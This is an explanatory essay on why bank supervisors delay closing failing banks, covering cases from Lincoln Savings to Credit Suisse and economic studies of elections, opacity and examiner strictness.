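Of 237 thrifts that were insolvent by ordinary accounting standards in 1982, 68 were solvent again by 1987, some of them because they had raised new capital, which a strict supervisor would have demanded anyway. Another 92 had closed or merged, and 77 were still open and insolvent. Kane and Yu also cite a finding that thrifts resolved between 1980 and 1988 had been insolvent for about 18 months on average, but that average leaves out the hundreds that had not yet been resolved at the end of 1988.

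### Lincoln Savings

Lincoln Savings, of Irvine, California, was a traditional thrift until American Continental, Charles Keating's Phoenix company, took control of it in the mid-1980s. In a report dated March 1986, federal and state examiners found that Lincoln had $1.2 billion in direct investments, about $600 million more than the rules allowed. Some records did not exist, and many of the loans were on raw land in Arizona. Seidman (1989), then chairman of the FDIC, told Congress in *Lincoln Savings and Loan Association of California* that his staff would have sought an immediate order to stop the hazardous operations if they had supervised Lincoln.

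The federal examiners came from the Federal Home Loan Bank of San Francisco, which supervised California thrifts for the Bank Board. They calculated that Lincoln had also lost $135 million, according to a congressional chronology described in the Los Angeles Times' *Gonzalez Rips Regulators Over Lincoln S&L*. In May 1987 the San Francisco officials recommended that the government appoint a conservator or receiver, which would have removed Lincoln from Keating's control.

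A month earlier, Senators Alan Cranston, Dennis DeConcini, John Glenn, John McCain and Donald Riegle, all of whom had received large contributions from Keating, had met twice with Bank Board officials. The press came to call them the Keating Five. According to the Senate Ethics Committee's findings, as reported by the Los Angeles Times (1991), the senators learned at the meetings that Lincoln was under criminal investigation, but Cranston and DeConcini kept helping Keating until the government seized the thrift. The San Francisco officials made their recommendation after the meetings, so the senators evidently did not deter them, and any effect the senators had was in Washington.

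When the recommendation arrived, Edwin Gray, the Bank Board's chairman, was due to leave on June 30. He later said that this was too soon to complete a seizure, but that the next board could have acted within two months. Instead, the board under his successor, Danny Wall, listened to Keating's complaints about the San Francisco regulators and found that regulators had leaked damaging information about Lincoln (Los Angeles Times, 1989). In May 1988 it took the case away from San Francisco and ordered a new audit. Keating had met Wall and Cranston on the same day in September 1987. That November Keating's lobbyist gave Cranston $250,000 for voter registration, and six days later Cranston telephoned Wall about Lincoln's troubles with San Francisco (Los Angeles Times, 1990).

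The new examination, reported in July 1988, found $800 million in problem assets, up from $47 million in 1986. Lincoln still met its regulatory capital requirement. According to the Los Angeles Times (1989), Washington officials maintained that the San Francisco audit had been incomplete and wrong on some points but conceded that their own conclusions led to the same result. American Continental filed for bankruptcy on April 13, 1989. The government took control of Lincoln the next day, 23 months after San Francisco had asked it to.

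The FDIC found Lincoln insolvent by about $800 million and expected a loss of $1.5 billion to $2 billion. By 1991 the cost to taxpayers was $2.6 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Key Events in the Keating Five Case* (1991). The delay did not cause all of this loss, since much of the bad land was already on Lincoln's books when the San Francisco regulators wanted to act. Seidman testified that Lincoln had bought most of its Texas and Colorado property in late 1984 and 1985, and its Arizona property between 1985 and 1987. He also could not say whether the 1988 examination had missed losses or Lincoln had incurred them afterwards.

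The Los Angeles Times' *No Political Influence in Lincoln Decision, Wall Says* reported that Wall admitted mistakes but told Congress that "no political figure influenced my decision". The Ethics Committee found that Cranston had linked fund-raising to official acts. It severely criticized DeConcini and Riegle and criticized Glenn and McCain more mildly, according to the Los Angeles Times (1991). These findings concerned the senators' conduct, and Wall could have misjudged Lincoln without their influence.

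### Why the officials waited

The simplest explanation for the forbearance is lack of money, since in 1983 the insurance fund had about a quarter of what it needed. But the shortage was itself a political choice. A cabinet group under Treasury Secretary Donald Regan opposed spending cash on the problem and urged the Bank Board to use notes and other measures that did not immediately add to the federal deficit. The industry then fought attempts to refill the fund in 1986 and 1987. Congress eventually let the fund borrow $10.8 billion, with a limit of $3.75 billion in any twelve months, when 672 thrifts were insolvent. Lack of money also doesn't easily explain the treatment of Lincoln, because in 1988 Wall's board resolved 222 other thrifts with $116 billion in assets, mostly with notes, guarantees and tax advantages.

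Many officials also believed that the insolvencies existed only on paper and that a thrift with enough cash to operate should stay open, which gave them a respectable reason to wait. Roger Mehle, a former assistant secretary of the Treasury, expressed this view in testimony when a failed thrift sued the Bank Board. He had argued elsewhere that thrifts received mortgage payments in cash, while most of the interest they owed was merely credited to savers' accounts.

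This view depended on hoping that interest rates would fall. Thomson points out that the bet was lopsided. A thrift loses when rates rise because borrowers keep their cheap mortgages, but it also misses much of the gain when rates fall far enough for borrowers with expensive mortgages to refinance. Even so, rates fell after 1982 and many traditional thrifts returned to profit. The number of insolvent thrifts kept rising because others had moved into property lending by then.

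Pressure from the industry and Congress mattered more once the Bank Board began a crackdown in 1984. Thrifts owned the regional home loan banks that supervised them, and the administration and key members of Congress joined the industry in opposing the crackdown. Enforcement remained light. GAO's *Troubled Thrifts* (1989) found that the Bank Board had taken no formal action against more than half of the 424 thrifts it was watching most closely.

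The FDIC's experience suggests that forbearance did less harm when the supervisor had money and restricted banks' growth. The FDIC insured mutual savings banks, which suffered from the same rise in interest rates. It closed some and let others operate with net worth certificates, but kept them on what the FDIC history calls "a tight leash". Their failures cost far less than those of the savings and loans.

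Fear of contagion seems to have played a small part. The FDIC history mentions only that the Reagan administration was anxious not to frighten the public with mass closures, and it gives far more space to money and doctrine. The average thrift had about $150 million in assets in 1980, and even Lincoln's deposits in 1988 equaled about 0.3 percent of the industry's assets. The administration worried about closing hundreds of thrifts at once, which is closer to "too many to fail" than to fear of losing one systemically important bank.

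Trouble spread from insolvent thrifts that stayed open. In Texas, these thrifts offered high interest rates to attract deposits, and by 1987 even sound banks and thrifts there had to pay about half a percentage point more than those elsewhere. Regulators then began merging the thrifts that paid the highest rates and replacing their expensive deposits, and in 1989 they got the money to take over insolvent ones. By the end of that year, Texas banks were paying only 0.08 percentage points more than banks in the rest of the country.

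## What did supervisors do about large banks in 2008 and 2023?

In 1989 Congress replaced the Bank Board with the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS). Two of the thrifts OTS supervised, IndyMac and Washington Mutual, failed within eleven weeks of each other in 2008. A 1991 US rule called prompt corrective action required OTS to take stricter measures, up to closure, as a thrift's capital ratios fell. But IndyMac counted as well capitalized until ten days before it closed, and Washington Mutual until the day it closed, so any action before then was left to OTS's judgment.

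Examiners sum up that judgment in a rating from 1 to 5. A 2 means the bank is fundamentally sound, a 3 means it gives some cause for concern, and a 4 means its practices or condition are generally unsafe.

### IndyMac

IndyMac grew from about $5 billion in assets in 2000 to more than $30 billion in early 2008. It made or bought mortgages, often without checking borrowers' incomes, and sold them to investors. OTS had as many as 40 examiners working on the bank at a time and rated it 2 until January 2008, except for a brief downgrade in 2001, according to the Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Material Loss Review of IndyMac Bank, FSB* (2009).

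The examiners noticed some of the problems early. In 2001 they found that IndyMac was using inflated appraisals for loans to home builders. They told its managers but left the matter out of the examination report. In 2003 they were concerned that IndyMac defined subprime loans so narrowly that it held too little capital against them. A year later OTS let it keep the definition, to simplify matters for the thrift. The examiners were slower to notice problems in a division that bought loans in bulk from other lenders, including $31 billion of them in 2006. IndyMac's internal auditors had reported problems there in 2005, but OTS did not examine the division until 2007. Rising house prices, which one examiner called a "wonderful deodorant to any sloppy or loose underwriting", hid much of the bad lending.

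In late 2007 investors stopped buying such loans, and IndyMac had to keep $10.7 billion of them. OTS lowered its rating to 3 on January 17, 2008. Under OTS guidance, a thrift with that rating whose condition was worsening rapidly should normally face a formal order. In March the FDIC calculated that IndyMac needed $2 billion to $3.5 billion of new money to survive. In April the OTS examiner in charge raised the possibility of a formal order, but worried that it would become public and make it harder for IndyMac to raise capital. A superior replied that publicity should not influence the decision. OTS took no action until June, when it signed an unpublished agreement that no court could enforce.

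An OTS official helped IndyMac report more capital than it had. To count as well capitalized, a thrift needed capital of at least 10 percent of its risk-weighted assets. Below that level, it needed the FDIC's permission to take brokered deposits, which brokers collect from savers and place with banks. IndyMac had come to depend on these deposits, increasing them from about $1.5 billion in August 2007 to $6.9 billion in March 2008.

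In May 2008 IndyMac's auditor proposed corrections that would have put its capital ratio for March 31 below 10 percent. According to the Treasury Office of Inspector General's *OTS Involvement With Backdated Capital Contributions by Thrifts* (2009), IndyMac's chief executive asked the director of OTS's western region on May 9 whether the thrift could record new capital as if it had arrived by March 31. The director agreed. IndyMac's parent company paid in $50 million that day, and the thrift moved the $18 million it needed into the earlier quarter. That was only about 0.06 percent of IndyMac's assets, but it kept the ratio above 10 percent, so IndyMac did not have to ask the FDIC for permission. The auditor accepted the entry only because OTS had approved it.

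Five other thrifts backdated capital. OTS's senior deputy director ordered one of the entries. OTS let three others stand, including one it had objected to beforehand, and made only one thrift reverse its entry. An OTS spokesman replied that every entry would have been acceptable if the thrift had recorded a promise of the money in time, so the cases came down to "a piece of paper in a file" (International Business Times, *U.S. bank regulators directed capital backdating*). IndyMac's parent had about $18.3 million in cash on March 31, but its board had intended the payment for the following quarter, and the regional director had approved the entry without asking for documents. IndyMac also disclosed publicly that recent downgrades of its securities would reduce its capital ratio to 9.27 percent. The Treasury Office of Inspector General concluded that OTS could have used this disclosure to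 begin prompt corrective action in May.

On June 26 Senator Charles Schumer released a letter expressing concern about IndyMac, and depositors withdrew $1.55 billion. OTS gave the thrift a draft of a formal order on July 3 and closed it on July 11, before the order took effect. OTS officials blamed the letter and said it had driven away a possible investor. But the head of the investment firm told the inspector general that the firm had never been seriously interested and that the letter had not affected its decision.

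IndyMac's failure cost the insurance fund an estimated $10.7 billion, about a quarter of its balance. Until 2007, OTS partly failed to see the danger, but it also let known faults continue. Its conduct from January 2008 was forbearance, because its own guidance called for an order. The examiner in charge feared that a public order would harm IndyMac itself, which is different from fearing contagion to other banks.

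### Washington Mutual

Washington Mutual, or WaMu, had about $300 billion in assets, ten times as much as IndyMac. In 2005 it moved into riskier mortgages, expecting to earn more than seven times as much from selling a subprime loan as from a fixed-rate one. Nearly half of the home loans it held at the end of 2007 let borrowers pay less than the interest due, which could make their debts grow. Just 14 WaMu employees oversaw more than 34,000 outside brokers, who brought in most of its mortgages.

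The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) knew about the weaknesses of Washington Mutual (WaMu). Its examiners spent more than 31,000 hours on each of the two examinations that began in 2007 and recorded 545 findings between 2003 and 2008, according to the Treasury and FDIC Offices of Inspector General's *Evaluation of Federal Regulatory Oversight of Washington Mutual Bank* (2010). Examiners repeatedly criticized the lending practices that later ruined the thrift. Yet OTS rated WaMu 2, on a scale where 1 is best and 5 is worst, every year from 2001 to 2007, and largely relied on WaMu's own computer system to track whether it had fixed the problems. When examiners criticized a department, WaMu often replaced its manager and then asked for time to let the new one settle in.

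*Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin* (Levin, 2010), delivered at a Senate hearing, quotes a 2005 email in which the examiner in charge explained the lack of action. The examiner found it hard to justify doing more than "constantly nagging" WaMu while it was not losing money. OTS's handbook allowed examiners to act before losses appeared, but WaMu's profits made forceful action hard to defend inside the agency. Those profits came from the lending that the examiners criticized.

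Levin also suspected that OTS was too close to WaMu, which paid 12 to 15 percent of the agency's fee income. In 2007 OTS's director, John Reich, called WaMu's chief executive "my largest constituent" in an email to staff. The email shows how Reich saw the relationship, but it doesn't prove that the fees bought leniency. OTS was just as lenient with IndyMac, which was a tenth of WaMu's size.

Banking regulators issued joint guidance on risky mortgages in October 2006. The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) gave its thrifts more time to comply, while the other agencies told their banks to comply promptly. Washington Mutual, one of the OTS thrifts, had calculated that compliance would cut its lending by a third. By the time OTS put the guidance into effect, investors had stopped buying subprime loans and Washington Mutual's lending had already fallen.

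The FDIC kept its own risk grades, from A for low concern to E for serious concern, and they worsened before the OTS rating did.

| Date | FDIC risk grade | OTS rating | Official capital category |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2003 | B | 2 | Well capitalized |
| July 2004 | B/C | 2 | Well capitalized |
| June 2007 | C | 2 | Well capitalized |
| March 2008 | D | 3 | Well capitalized |
| June 2008 | E | 3 | Well capitalized |

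The FDIC had trouble getting information about WaMu. Under an agreement between the agencies, it had to show that WaMu posed a heightened risk before its examiners could look more closely, but it needed that closer look to show the risk. In 2006 OTS initially refused a request because WaMu was still rated 2. In 2007 it let FDIC examiners in but would not show them the home loan files. The FDIC also misjudged the danger, accepting the rating of 2 until 2008 because borrowers were still paying and it did not foresee how far house prices would fall.

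In 2008 the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation disagreed openly about Washington Mutual (WaMu). OTS lowered WaMu's rating to 3 in February and asked its board to pass a resolution promising improvements, which WaMu's own staff drafted. Two OTS regional managers objected that the resolution required no specific corrections, but the western regional director approved it anyway. In June OTS announced a stronger agreement, and WaMu's chief executive pressed for delay. WaMu also persuaded OTS to drop a review of its board by an outside consultant. The agreement took effect on September 7 and was still informal, although OTS's policy called for formal action against a thrift that had repeatedly failed to keep its promises.

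The FDIC thought WaMu deserved a rating of 4 and needed another $5 billion of capital. The FDIC could have issued an order itself, but would normally have had to make a written request to OTS, wait 60 days and then ask its own board, on which the director of OTS sat. FDIC officials decided it would be easier to persuade OTS to change the rating. OTS agreed on September 18, a week before WaMu closed.

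William Isaac, a former chairman of the FDIC, said the conflict came from the agencies' different roles. A supervisor wants to nurse a bank back to health, but an insurer wants to deal with it early, while it is still worth something to a buyer. The FDIC also pushed for earlier action because it feared for its insurance fund. It estimated that liquidating WaMu would cost between $25.3 billion and $57.8 billion, and a loss in the middle of that range would have emptied the fund.

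The investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed on September 15, and WaMu's depositors withdrew $16.7 billion over the next eight days. OTS closed the thrift on September 25, and the FDIC sold it to JPMorgan for $1.89 billion the same day, at no cost to its insurance fund. The Los Angeles Times' *WaMu failed because of run on bank, former regulatory chief says* reported that Reich later blamed the run and the general loss of confidence in large banks. The Treasury and FDIC Offices of Inspector General thought losses on risky loans would have used up WaMu's capital even without the run, but they called it speculative to say that earlier action would have saved the thrift.

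The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) showed forbearance in enforcement at Washington Mutual. It had found problems at the thrift, had the power to act on them and had a policy that called for using that power. The case that OTS closed Washington Mutual too late is weaker, because the thrift still met its capital requirements at the time.

### Citigroup

Two months later, officials faced trouble at Citigroup, a bank they did not think they could close. Its balance sheet was about $2 trillion, nearly seven times WaMu's. It relied on more than $500 billion of uninsured foreign deposits, according to *SIGTARP on Citi Rescue* (2011), a post on the financial blog Naked Capitalism. Those deposits were more than ten times the roughly $45 billion that the insurance fund held when WaMu failed.

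SIGTARP's *Extraordinary Financial Assistance Provided to Citigroup, Inc* (2011), an audit by the inspector general for the bank bailout program, examined how the government decided to help Citigroup. Federal officials feared that the bank would fail unless the government gave it strong public support, and that its failure could do catastrophic damage to the economy. On November 23, 2008, after a weekend of negotiation, Citigroup accepted guarantees on some of its assets and $20 billion of new capital in exchange for preferred shares, according to a summary of the audit in beSpacific's *SIGTARP Audit* (2011).

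The worked example of the insolvent bank shows why officials could treat WaMu and Citigroup so differently. WaMu had a ready buyer, which limited the harm from closing it. Nobody could have bought all of Citigroup in a weekend, and closing it ten weeks after Lehman's collapse would have hit its foreign depositors and the banks that dealt with it. Officials are on record giving fear of contagion as their reason for keeping Citigroup open.

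The Citigroup bailout does not show that supervisors had been forbearing toward the bank in earlier years. Showing that would require evidence, like the OTS emails, that examiners found serious faults and their superiors declined to act.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank repeated the thrifts' mistake of the 1970s. It took deposits that technology companies could withdraw at any time and put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On March 8, 2023, it announced that it had sold bonds at a loss and needed new capital. Customers withdrew about $42 billion the next day, roughly a quarter of its deposits, and asked for about $100 billion more the following morning. WaMu had lost about 9 percent of its deposits in eight days. California's banking regulator closed Silicon Valley Bank on March 10.

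Seven weeks later, the Federal Reserve, which had supervised the bank, published a review led by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision. In the summary, the Federal Reserve (2023) blames the bank's managers first, for failing to manage their risks. The next two conclusions support different views of the supervisors.

One explanation is that supervisors did not fully appreciate how vulnerable Silicon Valley Bank had become as it grew larger and more complex. If so, there was little forbearance, because they failed to see the danger. Zahn (2023), in *Federal Reserve says it 'failed' in run up to Silicon Valley Bank*, reports that the Federal Reserve's review also faulted it for not anticipating the threat that the bank's failure would pose to the financial system. Supervisors had no strong reason to hurry if they thought the bank could do little damage and had time to improve.

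The other conclusion is that supervisors did too little about the vulnerabilities they had identified. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Supervisors had noted clear mismanagement months earlier, according to American Banker's *Fed's Barr*. They had spent more than seven months preparing an informal agreement that would have required the bank to correct its faults, but had not issued it. Barr wrote that they "failed to take forceful enough action". By that description, their conduct was forbearance and resembled OTS's treatment of WaMu.

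Each reading explains part of what happened. Supervisors usually give a bank some months to fix an open finding, so having 31 of them did not mean supervisors had decided the bank should close. But the findings justified demanding faster repairs, and the Federal Reserve had the power to do so. Supervisors probably moved slowly in part because they misjudged how quickly depositors could leave. An agreement that takes seven months to write may come soon enough when trouble builds over years, as it did at Lincoln Savings, but it comes too late to stop a two-day run.

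Barr also attributed the slowness to a shift in the Federal Reserve's supervisory policy, which he argued had lowered standards and hindered effective supervision. If so, examiners may have held back because they thought their superiors wanted them to. bankregblog, in *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, considers this one of the review's most interesting conclusions and also one of its most "nebulous". The American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa from the Fed* disputes the blame the review placed on the 2018 loosening of rules for midsize banks, and points instead to inflation and the Federal Reserve's own interest rate increases. Barr had taken charge of supervision only in July 2022, while the review covered the period from 2017, so the policy shift he criticized was mostly his predecessors' work. He may still be right, but this explanation reflected less badly on him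 than one that blamed the final months would have.

### Signature, First Republic and uninsured depositors

The run spread to other banks with many uninsured deposits, and New York's banking regulator closed Signature Bank on March 12. In its own review, the FDIC, which had supervised Signature, conceded that it could have acted sooner and more forcefully, and said that a shortage of examiners had delayed its work. Signature's case is therefore open to the same two readings as Silicon Valley Bank's, but its supervisor was also short of staff.

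About 90% of the deposits at each bank were above the $250,000 insurance limit. US law normally requires the FDIC to resolve a failed bank in the way that costs the insurance fund least, which can leave uninsured depositors with losses. The Treasury secretary can waive this requirement, on the recommendation of the FDIC and the Federal Reserve, if following it would seriously harm the economy or financial stability. On March 12 the government used this exception to protect all depositors at both banks. Neither bank was on the FSB's list of systemically important banks, so officials decided only after the banks had failed that their depositors' losses could endanger the system.

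Both banks had closed and their shareholders lost their investment, so the government did not forbear here. The decision could still make future forbearance easier if large depositors come to feel as safe as insured ones.

First Republic, a San Francisco bank with many wealthy customers, stayed open for another seven weeks. Eleven large banks deposited $30 billion there on March 16 to show confidence, and it borrowed heavily from the Federal Reserve and a Federal Home Loan Bank to pay the customers who left. On May 1 regulators closed it and sold it to JPMorgan, which took over all the deposits, so its uninsured depositors lost nothing even without the exception. It is harder to say whether those seven weeks count as forbearance. First Republic still met its capital requirements, and the delay gave the FDIC time to arrange a sale. But its old mortgages had lost value as interest rates rose,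 just as the thrifts' mortgages had around 1980, and its reported capital did not reflect most of that loss.

### Credit Suisse

Credit Suisse, Switzerland's second-largest bank, was in visible trouble for much longer. FINMA (2023), the Swiss financial supervisor, attributes the bank's collapse to poorly executed strategy, repeated scandals and management errors, which cost it the confidence of clients and investors. The American bank failures then sped up the loss of confidence, according to the Swiss Expert Group on Banking Stability. By mid-March 2023 withdrawals had brought the bank close to immediate insolvency. On March 19 the Swiss authorities arranged its takeover by UBS, the country's largest bank.

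FINMA saw the problems, stepped up its supervision over several years and imposed increasingly drastic measures, up to the limits of its legal powers, according to Swissinfo's summary of its report on the crisis. Thomas Hirschi, the head of its banks division, maintained that it had intervened "early and resolutely" and that preventing a bank's collapse was not its job. The bank's managers repeatedly resisted its instructions and responded by demanding regulatory relief, according to The Swiss Times' *Finma harshly criticizes former CS management* (2023). FINMA asked for stronger tools, including the power to impose fines. CDBF's legal commentary *FINMA’s admission of helplessness* treats the report as a confession of weakness.

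FINMA could remove managers or, as a last resort, withdraw the bank's license. But withdrawing a global bank's license would have meant closing it and risking contagion, so the threat was hard to believe. FINMA also had no power to fine, which left it few penalties between a reprimand and measures that could themselves frighten clients away. Legal limits and fear of the consequences could both have held it back.

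Lack of power cannot explain everything, because the clearest instance of forbearance in the Credit Suisse case was FINMA's own choice. In 2017 it relaxed the bank's capital requirements by granting relief on how the parent bank valued its subsidiaries when calculating its capital. Keeping the stricter requirement would have needed no new law. *Conduct of federal authorities in the context of the Credit Suisse crisis* (2024), the report of the Swiss parliament's Parliamentary Investigation Committee, blames years of mismanagement for the crisis and finds no official misconduct that caused it. But the committee criticizes FINMA for relaxing the requirements and regrets that its supervision was not more effective, according to a summary quoted by INSOL Europe, an association of insolvency professionals.

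The inquiry also credits the authorities with preventing a global financial crisis in March 2023. They did so with a takeover, although Switzerland had spent years preparing for the orderly resolution of a failing global bank. Al Arabiya's *Credit Suisse crisis shows lessons to learn, Swiss watchdog says* (2023) reported that FINMA had given Credit Suisse full marks for its resolution planning only months before the takeover.

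## What does the evidence say about the causes and costs of delay?

Case histories like those of Lincoln and WaMu show what particular officials feared or wanted, but not how often such motives delay a closure. Economists have therefore compared hundreds or thousands of banks at a time. Supervisors don't announce decisions to delay a closure, so researchers have to infer forbearance from which weak banks stayed open, and some of those banks may have been sounder than they looked.

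### Elections

Closing a bank would do the same harm to other banks whether or not an election is near, so if closures become rarer before elections, politics is the likely reason.

Brown and Dinç (2005), in *The Politics of Bank Failures*, followed the largest banks in 21 emerging markets during the 1990s. Governments took over or closed 40 of the 164 private banks in the sample between 1994 and 2000, and in 34 of those cases the government kept the bank open and ran it. Governments were much less likely to act against a failing bank before an election than after one, even when Brown and Dinç adjusted for the economy and the bank's finances.

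The pattern also appears in the United States, where Liu and Ngo (2014) found that a bank was about 45 percent less likely to fail in the year before an election for state governor. The effect doubled where the governor controlled both houses of the legislature. The election dates are fixed long in advance, so trouble at the banks cannot have influenced them. *Do elections delay regulatory action?* reports that regulators of American property and liability insurers were 78 percent less likely to intervene in the year before an election. These insurers have no depositors who could start a run, so contagion is an even less likely explanation.

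Politicians seem to postpone rescues as well as closures. In Germany, a county politician or a state-level association can rescue a troubled savings bank. In *The Political Economy of Decentralization*, Bian, Haselmann and colleagues (2020) found that banks got into trouble equally often throughout the electoral cycle, but that rescues by county politicians were 30 percent less likely in the year before an election. A rescue and a closure have opposite effects on a bank's owners, but either one shows voters that something has gone wrong.

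An election can explain a delay of some months, but not why many insolvent thrifts stayed open for years in the 1980s. This evidence also doesn't show whether governors pressured supervisors to delay or supervisors delayed to avoid a quarrel with governors.

### Many weak banks at once

In *Too Many to Fail?* (2011), Brown and Dinç returned to the same banks to ask whether a government treats a failing bank differently when the country's other banks are weak too. After adjusting for the bank's own capital and income, they found that takeovers were less common in weak banking systems. One might expect the opposite, because whatever hurt the other banks probably hurt this one as well. The takeover rate was 15 to 40 percent higher when the other banks' health was at the 75th percentile than when it was at the 25th. The effect remained after adjusting for economic growth, inflation, loans from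 the International Monetary Fund and national banking crises.

The effect was weaker where the government had a budget surplus or only a small deficit, which suggests that governments put off takeovers partly because they lack the money to pay for them.

Brown and Dinç also tested whether fear of contagion explained the delay. They found no clear sign that governments were gentler with banks that had borrowed heavily from other banks, as would be expected if governments waited because a failing bank owed money to others. Governments might also have been gentler with banks the public knew little about, for fear that a takeover would reveal bad news and frighten depositors elsewhere. But it made no clear difference whether the credit rating agency Moody's had rated the bank. The main effect remained after adjusting for both interbank borrowing and Moody's ratings.

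These tests are not very sensitive. Banks often lend to each other overnight, but Brown and Dinç had only annual balance sheets and did not know who the lenders were. Some lenders may have been state-owned banks ordered to support the failing bank. Brown and Dinç also did not test whether governments waited because few healthy banks were left to buy the failing ones, or because further closures would have pushed down the price of loans. Either would give a government a reason to wait, even if it acted purely in the public interest.

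When the banking system was weak, governments were more reluctant to act on larger banks. They were also less likely to take over the three largest banks in each country, whether Brown and Dinç measured size by assets, loans, deposits or spending on staff.

### Working backward from regulators' choices

*The Costs of Closing Failed Banks* (Kang, Lowery and Wardlaw, 2015) estimates, from many decisions to close a bank or wait, how costly American regulators thought it was to close banks of different kinds, beyond the cost to the insurance fund. In the worked example, waiting costs the insurer 16 more on average than closing the bank, so a regulator who understands this and still waits must expect to save at least that much in some other way.

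They found that regulators delayed because they wanted to defer costs, disliked closing the largest and smallest troubled banks, and faced political influence. The estimates combine costs to the public and to the regulator, so they cannot show which of the two bore the extra cost of closing a bank. Contagion might explain a reluctance to close the largest banks but not the smallest, which hints that some of the cost fell on the regulator.

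The study covered bank closures from 1986 to 1992 and from 2008 to 2012, and found these biases only in the earlier period (University of Texas at Dallas, *Study delves into regulators' decision-making in bank closures*, 2015). Wardlaw credited the agencies, which had examined their own conduct after the wave of failures and made "a massive attempt to fix the problems".

Supervisors may still have closed banks too late after 2008. Even a supervisor with no bias against closing any particular kind of bank may act late if a bank's accounts don't show its losses.

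### What supervisors knew

Late closure counts as forbearance only if the supervisor knew about the bank's problems. Correia, Luck and Verner used confidential supervisory ratings and found that supervisors usually did know by the time a bank failed. In the year before failure, 70 percent of failing banks had a rating of 5, the worst, and only 7 percent had a 1 or a 2. Silicon Valley Bank was unusual in having a 2.

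Supervisors were much worse at predicting failures years in advance. In conference slides on the same research, Correia and colleagues show that ratings predicted failures four to five years away less well than simple financial measures such as rapid growth in lending. They call the ratings "reactive, rather than proactive". Some supervisors who seemed patient early in a bank's decline therefore probably did not yet know it was in trouble.

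The ratings also help explain why waiting can seem reasonable. Only about 30 percent of banks rated 5, the worst rating, failed within the next three years. Some of the others probably survived because supervisors had made them change, so the figure does not show that they would have recovered if left alone.

### Opaque accounts

A supervisor can delay action more comfortably if nobody else can see how weak the bank is. Gallemore (2013), in *Does bank opacity enable regulatory forbearance?*, tested this on 7,435 American commercial banks, 258 of which failed between 2007 and 2010. Banks set aside money, called provisions, for loans they expect to go bad, and at a transparent bank these provisions rise as soon as trouble appears. Gallemore classed a bank as opaque if its provisions had little connection with the change in its bad loans in the same quarter and the next.

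To measure forbearance, Gallemore used each bank's capital and bad loans to predict its chance of failing within a year. If the bank stayed open, that chance was its score, so a 20 percent chance gave a score of 0.2. If it closed, it scored zero. Opaque banks had higher scores and were slightly less likely to fail. A typical increase in opacity went with a fall of 0.1 percentage points in the chance of failure, which averaged about 1 percent a year. A comparable increase in the capital ratio went with a fall of 2.4 points.

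The score cannot distinguish leniency from luck, because some banks with a 20 percent chance of failure will survive under any supervisor. Opaque accounts may also have misled the examiners, though Gallemore thought this unlikely because most of these banks were small and had a simple business of taking deposits and making loans.

Gallemore's working paper contains some of the best statistical evidence that fear of contagion affects supervisors. Opacity was clearly linked to forbearance among banks that both borrowed from and lent to other institutions in above-average amounts. Among the rest, the link was too weak to distinguish from chance. One would expect this pattern if supervisors used opaque accounts to protect connected banks. But when Gallemore measured connection by size, the difference between large and small banks was not statistically significant. Half the banks in the sample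 had assets of $147 million or less, so few of them could have endangered the financial system by failing.

The published version, *Bank financial reporting opacity and regulatory intervention* (Gallemore, 2022), counted severe enforcement actions as well as closures, and again found that regulators intervened less often at opaque banks. The link appeared mainly late in the crisis, when the agencies were probably short of staff and the insurance fund was at its lowest. State supervisors seemed to respond mainly to the weakness of banks in their own state, while federal supervisors seemed more concerned with matters such as the cost of resolving the bank.

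The link disappeared at banks that stock analysts or institutional investors followed. These professionals follow all the largest banks, so supervisors may be less able to use opaque accounts to hide delays there. Credit Suisse's troubles, for example, were public for years.

### Two examiners for the same bank

The studies so far compare banks that may differ in ways researchers cannot see. A better test would have a strict and a lenient supervisor examine identical banks. The United States comes close to this, because federal and state examiners take turns examining many state-chartered banks, usually 12 or 18 months apart. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal et al., 2014) compared their ratings of the same bank and found that federal examiners were systematically tougher. The bank posed the same risk of contagion whoever examined it, so at least some leniency comes from the supervisor.

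Correia and colleagues used this rotation to measure the effect of strict supervision in a crisis. They took banks whose last four examinations had alternated between state and federal examiners. Banks whose last examination before Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008 was led by the state were due for a federal team next, and the others were due for a state team, regardless of how sound they were. The two groups had been nearly identical at the end of 2007, with an average rating of about 1.58, capital of about 11 percent of assets and bad loans of 1.2 percent of all loans.

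The effects of a single examination lasted for years. As more banks failed, the agencies ran short of examiners and sent them mostly to banks already marked as troubled. A bank that a federal team had downgraded early therefore stayed under closer supervision, and the gap between the two groups' ratings closed only in 2014.

The table gives the estimated effect of a federal examination within 18 months of Lehman's collapse. The outcomes run to the end of 2013.

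| Outcome | Average in the sample | Effect of stricter supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a rating of 3 or worse | 21% | +9.5 points |
| Chance of a public enforcement action | 18% | +5.7 points |
| Chance of failure | 3.4% | +3.2 points |
| Time from Lehman's collapse to closure, for failed banks | 962 days | −432 days |
| Insurance fund's loss, as a share of the failed bank's assets | 22% | −9.2 points |
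| Growth in lending from mid-2008 | 14% | −5.8 points |

Correia and colleagues find that stricter supervision raised American banks' chance of failure by almost as much as the average failure rate. The increase was 4.3 percentage points at banks in areas where house prices had fallen most, compared with 2.1 elsewhere. They conclude that supervisors using one standard let some banks stay open in a condition that called for closure under another standard in use at the time.

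Stricter examiners made banks admit more losses and pay lower dividends, with the difference over the period equal to 1.4 percent of the banks' pre-crisis assets. Although strictly supervised banks kept more money, they reported slightly less capital than leniently supervised banks. Correia and colleagues take this as a sign that the leniently supervised banks were overstating their capital. Strict supervision did not lead owners to put in noticeably more new money.

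### Did strictness save money?

Under strict supervision, the insurance fund lost an estimated 9.2 percentage points less on each failed bank, a reduction of about two-fifths from the typical loss of 22 percent of assets. But the estimate is based on only 116 failed banks, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about 19 points. The estimate for speed is also imprecise, with a plausible range from about two months to more than two years.

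Correia and colleagues calculate that closing banks sooner accounts for at most about a third of the saving, or 3.2 points. Lower dividends also left more money in the banks, and better accounts may have helped the FDIC sell them. Strict supervisors probably also closed some banks that were in better condition, which would lower the average loss even if closing a given bank sooner saved nothing.

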